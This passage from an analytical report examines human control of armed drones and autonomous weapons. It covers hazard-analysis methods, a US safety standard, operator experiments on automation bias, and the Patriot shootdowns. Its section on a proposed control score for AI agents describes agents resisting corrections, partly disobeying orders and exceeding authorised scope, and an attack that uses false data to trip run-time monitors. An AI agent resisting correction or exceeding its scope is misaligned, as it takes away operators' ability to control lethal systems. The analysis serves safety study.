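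The diagram also shows that the commander's change goes straight to the flight computer. Unless someone tells the operators, they will still expect the aircraft to fly home.

In the third step, the analyst checks each command for four ways it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas say these four are provably complete. The table applies them to the command "continue the attack", which the flight computer may give itself once the link is down.

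| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The computer breaks off an attack on a valid target | H-3 | Old |
| Given when it causes harm | The computer continues although a bus has stopped beside the target | H-1 | New |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The computer treats a one-second gap as a lost link and commits to the attack just before an abort arrives | H-1 | New |
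| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The computer keeps chasing a vehicle beyond the authorised area | H-2 | New |

Each of these commands is unsafe only in certain contexts. Continuing is right if the target is still a tank standing alone, so the analysis does not lead to a simple ban on that command.

Both settings appear in the table, but the analysis doesn't show which is better. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, in which the analyst does not ask how likely each case is, and the commander needs to know that too. Suppose that jamming cuts the link in 20 of 100 approved attacks, and that the operator would have aborted one of those 20. Under the old setting, the unit gives up 19 right strikes to avoid one wrong one. Under the new setting, it makes all 20, including the wrong one. The STPA does identify what to measure, which is how often jamming occurs during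 an attack and how often the scene changes in the last 90 seconds.

The last step is to write causal scenarios, which explain how the harm could happen. One kind explains why a controller gives an unsafe command or fails to give a necessary one. Suppose the commander changes the setting between shifts, but the night operator's screen shows the same "link lost" message as before. The operator sees friendly troops approaching the target, and then the video cuts out. The operator assumes that the aircraft has turned for home, moves on to the next aircraft, and does not radio the troops to take cover. This is an example of asynchronous evolution, because the setting has changed but the display and the operator's training have not.

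The other kind of scenario explains why a safe command has no effect. In this scenario, the operator sees a bus pull up beside the target and immediately presses abort. The aircraft is already inside the jammed area, so it never receives the command and strikes the target. The operator reacted correctly, and the flight computer did what its designers intended. Before the change, the same jamming would have made the aircraft return home.

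Analysts turn such scenarios into requirements. In this case, they could require the operator's screen to show which loss-of-link setting is active, and approvals to expire after a fixed time. Each requirement also alters the controls, so the analyst has to examine it in the same way. For instance, a 60-second approval would expire before the aircraft reached its target.

Building scenarios is the least systematic part of the method because it depends on what the analyst can imagine. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for this step, partly to help new practitioners who get stuck and to give reviewers a way to find gaps.

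Leveson and Thomas also report that in many comparisons, STPA found every causal scenario that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. However, they developed STPA themselves, and the evidence they cite is presentations at workshops devoted to it. Armed forces seldom publish hazard analyses of their weapons, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well STPA works on them.

### When nothing breaks

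The older methods include failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts divide a system into components, list the ways each one can fail and trace the effects of each failure. For the drone unit, the components would include the motor, the battery, the camera and the radio receiver.

This analysis would catch one effect of the commander's change. A failed receiver used to send the aircraft home, and now it leaves the aircraft attacking without supervision, so an analyst who updated the list would rate that failure as more serious. But the receiver works in both scenarios above. An analyst who examines only components can miss the enemy jammer and the operator relying on yesterday's briefing, because neither is a component failure.

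Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case from the US Navy. Several aircraft were ferrying missiles, and one pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft ahead and firing a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot had followed the plan and the software had worked as designed, so a search for broken parts would have found none.

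Component-by-component analysis assumes that components behave the same way alone as they do together, and that they do not influence each other through feedback loops. These assumptions often fail for human control. For example, an operator who watches a video and corrects an aircraft is part of a feedback loop. Estimates of failure probability also assume that failures occur at random, but a software fault recurs whenever the same conditions do, and operators often make the same mistake for the same reason.

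FMEA is still useful for parts that wear out. A unit needs to know how often its motors and batteries fail, and STPA doesn't provide failure rates. Leveson and Thomas accept that the older assumptions are accurate enough for the electromechanical systems they were designed for. The drone unit could sensibly use FMEA for the airframe and STPA for the arrangement of commands, displays and people around it.

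### How the US standard grades software

The US military's general standard for system safety, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, normally ranks a risk by severity and probability. Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, and any hazard that could kill someone is catastrophic. For software, the standard does not rely on probability, because past data cannot show how likely a particular function is to fail. It combines severity with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. The three highest categories of control are the most relevant to weapons:

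| Software control category | Meaning | Example in the drone unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The software controls hazardous hardware, and no one can detect a problem and intervene in time | An aircraft continues its attack under jamming |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The software controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene | An operator has a working link and enough time to veto |
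| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | The software issues a command that another controller has to complete, and independent backups cover each defined hazard | An operator has to approve each strike |

Severity and category together determine a criticality index, which sets how rigorously developers have to analyse and test the software. Software that could kill someone has index 2 if it is in category 3. Developers then have to analyse its requirements, architecture and design, and test its safety in depth. If the drone unit replaces approval with a veto, the targeting software moves to category 2 and its index becomes 1, the most demanding level. Developers then also have to analyse the code.

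The index stays at 1 if potentially lethal software moves from category 2 to category 1, as the guidance software does under the commander's new loss-of-link setting. Before the change, the operator could abort the strike while the link worked, and the aircraft returned home if the link failed. Under the new setting, nobody can stop the strike once jamming starts, but the required rigour of testing is the same as before.

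A function can also change category without any change to the software. If an operator oversees so many aircraft that no one could respond within the veto period, the function fits the description of category 1, even if it is still documented as category 2. The standard's note on displays that call for immediate action by an operator does mention time, but it assumes that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for a response. This wording is presumably a drafting error, since it describes an operator with no time to spare.

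The required analyses are also limited because they suit conventional software better than machine learning. A recognition model's behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, so reading its code reveals little about which vehicles it will confuse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues find that current certification procedures are based on conventional systems and give little clear guidance on measures specific to AI. The Department of Defense itself says it is imperative to develop system safety engineering further, given the coming influx of autonomous systems and AI.

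The standard is more helpful on alterations made after a system enters service. It requires the office responsible for the system to keep hazard records current as users, missions and interfaces change, as well as hardware and software, and to have a procedure for informing its risk managers of such changes. It also warns that a measure optimised for one discipline may create hazards in another, as happened with the drone unit's remedy for jamming.

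It also ranks remedies by effectiveness. Designing the hazard out is best, followed by changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety devices and warning devices. Procedures and training come last, and developers should avoid relying on them alone when a hazard could kill. By that ranking, briefing the operators on the new loss-of-link setting is the weakest response, and a warning on their screens would be somewhat better.

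However, these duties may not cover the commander's change. If the developers supplied both settings, switching between them creates no new software version, and a risk manager who tracks only versions would not learn of it. The standard calls for an assessment of each hazard "across all system modes", so the developers should have examined both settings before delivery. But they could not have known where the enemy would place its jammers or how the unit would brief its night shift.

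The current edition of the standard, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012 and has been amended once. The Pentagon briefing *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) explained that the amendment, Change 1 of September 2023, added material on reducing civilian harm. By the time of the briefing, a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and its options included revising, replacing or cancelling the standard. If the Pentagon chose revision, the Air Force would prepare an edition called 882F. GlobalSpec's standards catalogue lists Change 1 as the most current version (*Standard Practice System Safety*, 2023), and the document history in another of its entries contains no 882F (*Standard Practice for System Safety*, 1996).

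### A control score for AI agents

Analysts usually carry out a hazard analysis before a system enters service or after it changes. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes also measuring the quality of human control continuously during a mission. It concerns AI agents, which are systems that use large language models to interpret orders, make plans, operate software tools and work with other agents. Sahoo identifies six ways people can lose control of such agents and assigns each a metric from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

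| Control failure | Metric | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence: the agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it | Agreement between the intended and the actual meaning | 0.7 |
| Correction absorption: the agent accepts a correction but hardly changes what it does | Actual change in behaviour as a share of the intended change | 0.6 |
| Belief resistance: the agent's own assessment outweighs the operator's | 1 minus the largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's | 0.6 |
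| Commitment irreversibility: small permitted steps add up to something nobody can undo | Unspent share of a budget for irreversible steps | 0.3 |
| State divergence: the operator's picture of the agent becomes outdated | Freshness of the last confirmed update | 0.5 |
| Cascade severance: one compromised agent sets off defensive reactions in others, until the operator loses the group | Share of agents that respond and behave consistently | 0.7 |

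The six metrics are then combined by taking the lowest.

Control Quality Score = the lowest of the six metrics

A score above 0.8 means normal operations. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander monitors the agents more closely. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and their budgets for irreversible steps are frozen. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they need explicit approval for anything except holding position and protecting themselves. Below 0.2, they switch to a preset safe behaviour, such as returning to base. A separate layer of software, like the run-time monitors in other safety-critical systems, enforces these limits, so they do not depend on the agents having a reason to defer.

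Several of the metrics directly measure parts of Leveson's loop. The belief gap measures the difference between the agent's picture of the situation and the operator's, and the freshness metric measures how old the operator's information about the agent is. They could in principle reveal asynchronous evolution during a mission, which an analysis completed months earlier could not. The concern behind the proposal also has some empirical support, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents in their tests had exceeded their authorised scope.

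To illustrate the framework, Sahoo describes an imaginary mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing.

| Minute | Event | Score | Response level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission starts | 0.92 | Normal |
| 23 | False sensor data from an enemy convince three drones that there is a valuable target | 0.64 | Closer monitoring |
| 28 | The commander tells the drones to disregard the target, and one of them only partly complies | 0.58 | Reversible actions only |
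| 33 | The commander resets that drone's assessment and flags the false source | 0.71 | Closer monitoring |
| 45 | The commander confirms the state of all the drones at a scheduled checkpoint | 0.86 | Normal |

Sahoo concludes from this scenario that continuous monitoring detects a loss of control before catastrophe, and that the corrective measures restore control without ending the mission. But all the numbers in the scenario are invented and the thresholds are assumed, and Sahoo acknowledges that the metrics need calibration against real data. The scenario can therefore show only whether the rules work together as intended, and in several places they do not.

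### Problems in the arithmetic

The overall score's recovery to 0.86 is inconsistent with the budget for irreversible steps. Each action uses between 0 and 1 point of a drone's 5-point budget, and the total used can only grow. By minute 28, the metric for this budget has fallen to 0.71, so 29% of the budget, or 1.45 points, has been used. The overall score is the lowest of the six metrics, so it cannot rise above 0.71 unless the budget is increased. A score of 0.86 would require a budget of at least about 10.4 points, so that the 1.45 points used made up no more than 14% of it.

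The paper's appendix allows commanders to "authorize budget replenishment", but neither the scenario nor the appendix mentions anyone doing so here. Even if the commander had, the score would have risen because the accounts changed, and the drones' earlier actions would be no easier to undo.

The budget is also frozen once a drone has used more than 2 of its 5 points, because the metric then drops below 0.6. From then on, the drone may take only reversible actions. A single action uses at most 1 point, so a drone can use at most 3 points without further permission, which leaves the metric at 0.4. The alert for this metric, set at 0.3, would never go off. Sahoo's rules also have the drone pause for a new authorisation when all 5 points are gone, but it would never reach that point.

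The correction metric, which divides the measured effect of a correction by a target, also changes scale during the mission. At the start, an effect of 0.92 gives a metric of 0.92, which implies a target of 1. At minute 28, an effect of 0.4 gives 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. If the target were 1 throughout, the score at minute 28 would be 0.40, on the boundary of the next, stricter level. If it were 0.6 throughout, the starting score would be 0.95.

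### What the score can miss

On Sahoo's figures, the score falls to 0.58 because of the belief gap, while the correction metric is 0.67. With the same gap, the score would have been 0.58 even if every drone, including the disobedient one, had obeyed perfectly. The belief metric drops below 0.6 as soon as an agent's confidence in one assessment differs from the operator's by more than 0.4. An enemy who can create such a gap with false data can therefore restrict all eight drones without damaging or taking control of any of them.

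Sahoo calls this danger "denial-of-governance" and suggests defences that include keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved limits. That would make an attack harder to plan, but it would also make it harder for the unit's own commander to predict when the drones will stop.

The belief metric also measures agreement rather than accuracy. If the false data had deceived the operator too, the metric would have stayed high while the operator and the drones prepared to act on a target that did not exist. If the drones are right and the operator is wrong, the score falls, and resetting the drones' assessments removes the correct information. A force could improve its score by giving operators and agents the same sources, but this would make them more likely to make the same mistake.

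The score is the lowest of the six metrics, so it doesn't reflect changes in the others while they stay above that value. Sahoo argues that the score at minute 28 reflects the combined effect of two metrics getting worse, but it would be the same if the second had stayed perfect. An alteration that weakens five aspects of control will also leave the score unchanged if the sixth remains the lowest. A force that wants to compare control before and after an alteration should look at the six metrics separately.

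The framework would give little protection against the drone unit's loss-of-link problem. Sahoo's rules allow an agent that has missed a checkpoint to take only reversible actions, which would rule out a strike. But the checkpoints in the scenario are 15 minutes apart, and the drone unit's attack takes 90 seconds, so a jammed aircraft would usually hit its target before it missed a checkpoint. Much more frequent checkpoints would solve this, but jamming would then stop attacks again, the problem that led the commander to change the setting.

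Sahoo also proposes that countries standardise the metrics so that they can assess each other's systems and verify treaties. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain why this would be difficult. Arms control inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check. For example, inspectors under a 1987 US–Soviet treaty used neutron readings to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. There is no equivalent measurement for AI. Several of Sahoo's metrics depend on an agent's own reports of its confidence and state, or on a judgement of how different two meanings are. A foreign inspector would have little reason to trust either, particularly if the thresholds were secret.

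The framework's safety measures also take up the operator's time. When the score falls below 0.8, the commander has to hold more checkpoints and review the metrics more closely. If it takes 30 seconds to confirm the state of one drone, checking eight takes four minutes, which is 27% of one person's time with a checkpoint every 15 minutes and 80% with one every five. Studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that performance suffers above 70%. Sahoo accepts that the combined workload needs testing against research on human operators. Until then, it is unclear whether the extra checks would help a commander regain control or leave too little time to exercise it.

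## Experiments with operators and war games

The formal models above assume that an operator catches the same share of wrong targets under consent as under veto, and Sahoo's framework assumes that a commander can fit in extra checkpoints. Researchers can test such assumptions by giving people a simulated system, changing one control and measuring what happens. Most of these experiments are small and use simple tasks, but some participants were professional pilots or military cadets.

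### Consent and veto with several drones

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, consent and veto in a simulated search for targets. Twelve people supervised one, two or four drones, and some of them had software that gave wrong advice 5% of the time.

Consent appeared to give better performance and more trust than both alternatives with up to four drones, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), a review of research on controlling several vehicles. Consent also led to the best ratings of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and about to happen. When the software was less reliable, trust fell as the number of drones grew, but it improved when people took an active part in planning and decisions.

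These results support keeping the approval step, at least while the operator has few drones. Under consent, the operator must decide on every action, so the work grows with the number of drones. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite later experiments in which performance under consent dropped sharply as workload rose. They also cite evidence that veto can improve performance when one person schedules and carries out the tasks of several drones. In a simulated mission against air defences, operators did well at every level of automation when their workload was light, but performance fell when it was heavy. The estimated limit for that mission was five aircraft per operator.

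The results are compatible if the value of an approval step depends on how much spare time the operator has. A force that tests consent with two drones per operator therefore can't assume the result will hold with six. If it compares consent with veto only after assigning six, veto may well look better, although giving each operator fewer drones might have solved the same problem.

Better performance under veto does not necessarily mean fewer wrong strikes, since a mission score can rise because more gets done. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues think veto can work well for shutting down a reactor close to a critical state. They consider it dangerous in command and control, where much is uncertain, because operators become more likely to accept the software's recommendations without checking them.

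Requiring operators to approve a system's plans does not prevent mistakes. In a 2006 experiment described in the review, Dunlap and colleagues had operators supervise four, six or eight combat drones. The software proposed routes and targets, and the operator could accept the plan, reject it or submit another. Most proposals were correct, and the operators got used to accepting them automatically. They killed more non-targets at higher levels of automation. The final design allowed only four drones per operator.

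An operator with a veto must also decide when to use it. There may be little evidence early on that the machine is wrong, but an operator who waits for more may run out of time. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, call this the dilemma of "management by exception", the usual term for control by veto in this research. They explored it with working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using the rules of a proposed system that gives aircraft more freedom to choose their paths and leaves the controller to manage only the exceptions. In the drone unit, a longer veto period would give operators more evidence but also give targets more time to escape.

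### When approval stops catching errors

An approval step works only if the person notices when something is wrong with the proposal. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who each flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. The cockpit automation proposed how to carry out an instruction, and the pilot could allow or refuse it. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, while in others the automation carried out a sound instruction inappropriately.

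The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the fault was in how the automation carried out the instruction, particularly when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force, gives an example of automation doing more than the pilot expects. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete every altitude restriction on the approach. That makes sense if the aircraft will land from the opposite direction, but not if it is only moving to a parallel runway. Pilots often miss the deletion because they have no reason to look for changes they didn't ask for. An operator in the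 drone unit could make the same mistake if, after an update, approving a target also authorised the aircraft to search for similar vehicles nearby. An operator who checked only the target would find nothing wrong.

Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study of a change that loaded instructions from air traffic control straight into the flight computer and autopilot, so pilots no longer had to enter them by hand. In one instruction, air traffic control told the crew to descend to an altitude above their current one. Pilots with automatic loading were less likely to notice the contradiction, and the aircraft climbed. Because they were less aware of their current altitude, they also reacted late or in the wrong way, for example by looking for a fault in the autopilot.

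Typing in the altitude seems to have kept pilots aware of where the aircraft was, although it was not meant as a safety check. A force that automates a tedious step in targeting, such as copying coordinates from one screen to another, could remove a similar check without realizing it. A hazard analysis might also miss the check, because its diagram would show the manual step only as a way of sending a command.

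Display design also affects whether pilots notice errors. In another simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. Overrides can also be hard to use. In a study of pilots of highly automated aircraft, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding the automation concerned reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. An operator may therefore find it easy to press an abort button but hard to enter the command that should follow, such as a new route or a different target.

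Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control, and also when they had low trust in the automation. The second result is the opposite of what one would expect from automation bias, because pilots who distrust the automation should check it more. Telling operators to be suspicious of new software may therefore not help them find its errors.

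Automation can sometimes help people notice problems. Olson cites studies in which pilots had to detect failures while flying instrument approaches with the autopilot on. The automation could improve their performance if it reduced their workload without taking away feedback. In the drone unit, software that flies the aircraft might similarly free the operator to study the target, as long as the operator can still see what the aircraft is doing.

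### More automation and better software

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the systems by how much of the work the automation did, from gathering and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. As the automation did more, routine performance clearly improved and workload tended to fall, though the pattern for workload was weaker. But operators' situation awareness got worse, and so did their performance when the automation failed.

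The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. An example is the move from software that outlines every vehicle in a picture to software that proposes which vehicle to strike. The operator has the same approval button in both cases, so forces that consider control by consent safe may overlook the change. A unit that makes this move may lose much of its operators' ability to handle failures, even if nobody has suggested removing the need for their consent.

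Greater accuracy can have a similar effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that across earlier experiments, people consistently made significantly more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. This may be partly because they get less practice at spotting mistakes. If the drone unit's software makes one mistake in every 10 proposals and an operator reviews 200 in a shift, the operator sees about 20 mistakes. If an update reduces the rate to one in 1,000, the operator sees one mistake every five shifts on average, and has to recognise it after approving hundreds of correct proposals in a row.

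More accurate software can still be worth having because fewer mistakes reach the operator. But operators may not catch the same share of them as before, so the force has to measure that share again with the new software, using realistic errors that are as rare as they would be in actual use.

### Advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people give up their own judgement when a machine disagrees. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its assessment, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times.

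The robot's assessments were random, and it agreed with the participant half the time, whether or not the participant was right. It had said when introducing itself that it could make mistakes. Participants were reminded that their own mistakes could kill children, but they never learned whether an answer had been correct.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
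| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot disagreed in only half the trials, and people almost never changed their answer when it agreed. Even so, its advice, which contained no information, substantially reduced accuracy over all trials, to about 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

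In the first experiment, participants who gave way to the robot had an average confidence of 49% in their original answer, compared with 66% among those who kept it. In the second, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Giving way is reasonable for someone who believes the robot is better. The belief was wrong, but participants had no way to correct it because nobody told them how they or the robot were doing. Operators are in much the same position if their unit never tells them what their strikes hit.

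The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants reversed their identifications in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that only displayed text. Making an interface less human would therefore probably do little to reduce deference.

A common proposal is to have operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Every participant in these experiments did so, and most still deferred to the robot. Because no group saw the robot's assessment first, the results do not show whether recording an answer helped. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying a required period of deliberation before the advice, or giving advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced overtrust.

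Such deference could weaken an approval step. In the earlier example of the drone unit, the operator reviewed 6 wrong targets and rejected 4.8 of them. If the operator gave way in 58% of those disagreements, about 2 rejections would remain, and wrong strikes under consent would rise from 1.2 to 4. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for an operator with a clear picture, because the experiment made the images hard to remember. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy", which a wrong strike requires, than to change "enemy" to "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble military procedures and was not particularly stressful.

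*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on who is most likely to defer. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified aircraft in a national security scenario, received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answer.

People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with superficial knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

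This pattern suggests that a short introductory course on AI could leave operators more prone to automation bias than no course. The survey can't confirm this, because it compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. A force would have to test the same operators before and after the course to find out.

People's answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. What a unit tells its operators about new software may therefore change how they use it. If a commander announces that an update has passed all its tests, operators may check the software's proposals less carefully from the first day.

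### What military samples show

Much of this evidence comes from students and online volunteers, so it may not apply to military crews, who train for their tasks and expect to live with the consequences. Two recent studies used cadets, who are more like those crews.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft identification experiment to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, offering a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

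That result is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that military education caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, and they all came from one American institution, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The cadets also took the survey later. Horowitz and Kahn had written up the public's results by June 2023, so the cadets had about two more years to get used to chatbots and their mistakes. A fairer comparison would test cadets and civilians in the same month, or the same cadets at the beginning and end of their training.

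The other study looked at moral advice instead of target recognition. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months in a realistic command-and-control simulation. The cadets were randomly assigned either a robot adviser (41 cadets) or a human one (21 cadets). Robot and human advisers did the same work, such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

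At the end, each cadet faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million. After the cadet's first choice, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. The cadet chose again. The adviser then gave the opposite recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths, and the cadet made a final choice.

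After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same whether the recommendation came from the robot (49%) or the human (48%). After the second, 28 of those 30 changed again, 16 of them back to their original answer. Overall, 19 cadets finished with an answer that protected civilians more than their first had, and only one with an answer that protected them less.

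Few cadets wrote that they were simply following the adviser, and Tossell and colleagues conclude that the advice worked by changing how cadets weighed the considerations. But every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice. Some cadets may have changed their answer because someone asked them again, or because they thought the exercise expected it. The results are therefore better evidence that the robot and the human had about the same influence than of how large that influence was.

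Surveys of military personnel are a weaker guide than experiments to how they will act with AI, because respondents may sincerely but wrongly predict whether they would defer to a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Lushenko and Sparrow, in which some military respondents trusted AI in principle but had conservative views on its appropriate use and oversight. Several cadets in Tossell's study expressed similar caution, and one wrote of not trusting "the morals of a computer". As a group, though, the cadets with the robot changed their answers as often as those with the human.

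The cadets were not experienced crews either, and those in Tossell's study were 19 years old on average. The most experienced people in these studies were probably Olson and Sarter's pilots, who knew the type of aircraft and still missed many conflicts. The evidence suggests that military education may reduce automation bias, but it gives no reason to think that professional skill removes it.

None of these experiments reproduced the danger of combat. The closest they came was time pressure, which made the pilots worse at finding conflicts. Olson also cites a review of decision-making under time pressure, which found that people use less information, or use it more superficially, and tend to stick to one strategy. Combat would probably make checking worse for the same reasons. The size of the effect is unknown, and researchers can't ethically expose people to the fear needed to measure it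 in a laboratory.

### RAND's war game

An alteration may also affect an opponent, which experiments with a single operator can't show. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND, examined this through a war game about a future crisis in which the sides had different mixes of human and machine decision-making.

In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that the mix of humans and machines on each side can affect how a crisis escalates. They expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

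Suppose the drone unit guards a disputed border, and the other side sends a vehicle a short way across as a warning. If an operator must consent to each strike, they might recognise the warning and hold fire. After a switch to veto, the aircraft strikes unless someone recognises the warning and vetoes the strike in time. The other side sees only the strike and may conclude that a commander decided to start a fight. This can happen even if the operator's workload and the software's accuracy stay the same.

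A war game like RAND's can reveal such a sequence and help planners look for it. It can't establish how likely the sequence is, because the outcome depends on the scenario and the few people playing. To test whether veto makes escalation more likely, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times with different players and change only the control setting.

### Alterations that remain untested

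Researchers have paid most attention to changes in the default and in workload. Besides the comparisons of consent and veto, Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004), in *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, varied the number of drones per operator and the symbols that marked targets. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested three rates at which automation proposed new plans to an operator supervising several different vehicles. Experimenters have also varied the software's accuracy and how it presents its advice.

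Other alterations have received much less attention. None of the experiments above added a second person to approve each strike, so they do not show whether two people check more carefully than one or whether each relies on the other to check. The experiments also did not move the human decision from the moment of attack to an earlier stage of planning, or change what a drone does when it loses its communications link.

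The advisers were also simpler than the AI systems that forces are now buying. Holbrook's robot answered at random, and Tossell's adviser gave recommendations that the researchers had written in advance. A current language model can give reasons for its recommendation and answer objections, which could make it easier for operators to find its mistakes or harder for them to resist its advice.

The most important gap in these studies may be that they do not test the effects of changing the controls. They compare one arrangement with another, and participants know which one they are using. In a real unit, operators may work under one setting for months and then have to use another, sometimes after a poor briefing or none. Their habits would still suit the old setting, so the first few shifts could be more dangerous than either arrangement once people are used to it. Researchers could test this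 by training operators under consent until approval becomes routine, switching the simulator to veto, and counting the mistaken strikes in the hours that follow.

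## What accident investigations found

Crews sometimes have to work under a new setting during a war. If people die soon after the change, investigators can reconstruct its effects, which experimenters have rarely tried to measure. The fullest record concerns Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, which shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Commanders altered the controls after the first shootdown.

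### How Patriot crews came to rely on automatic mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its semi-automatic mode is a form of control by consent, and its automatic mode is a form of control by veto.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with Patriot as an engineering psychologist, most recently at the US Army Research Laboratory. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A high level of automation was reasonable in a nuclear war, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is more likely. Its automatic mode also gives operators few chances to influence an engagement.

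When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Upgrades from 1988 gave the system a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each step. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley heard of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no battery hit one. The Army left the war confident in automatic mode, though Patriot's record did not justify much confidence. The military and the manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed success rates of up to 80%, but congressional auditors later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a 2004 news report.

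Hawley writes that over the next 12 years, the Army also reduced the crews' experience and training. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that the officers who direct engagements had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

By 2003, crews therefore had more automation and less practice supervising it. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if someone is at the controls.

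### The loss of the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent towards a base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence and killed both airmen.

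The official British account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an RAF board of inquiry. The board first looked at identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft automatically answers a coded radio query. The Tornado did not answer, and the board thought its IFF equipment had probably lost power. The board also found that some power failures gave the crew no warning, so they had no reason to use the procedures for flying with a broken IFF.

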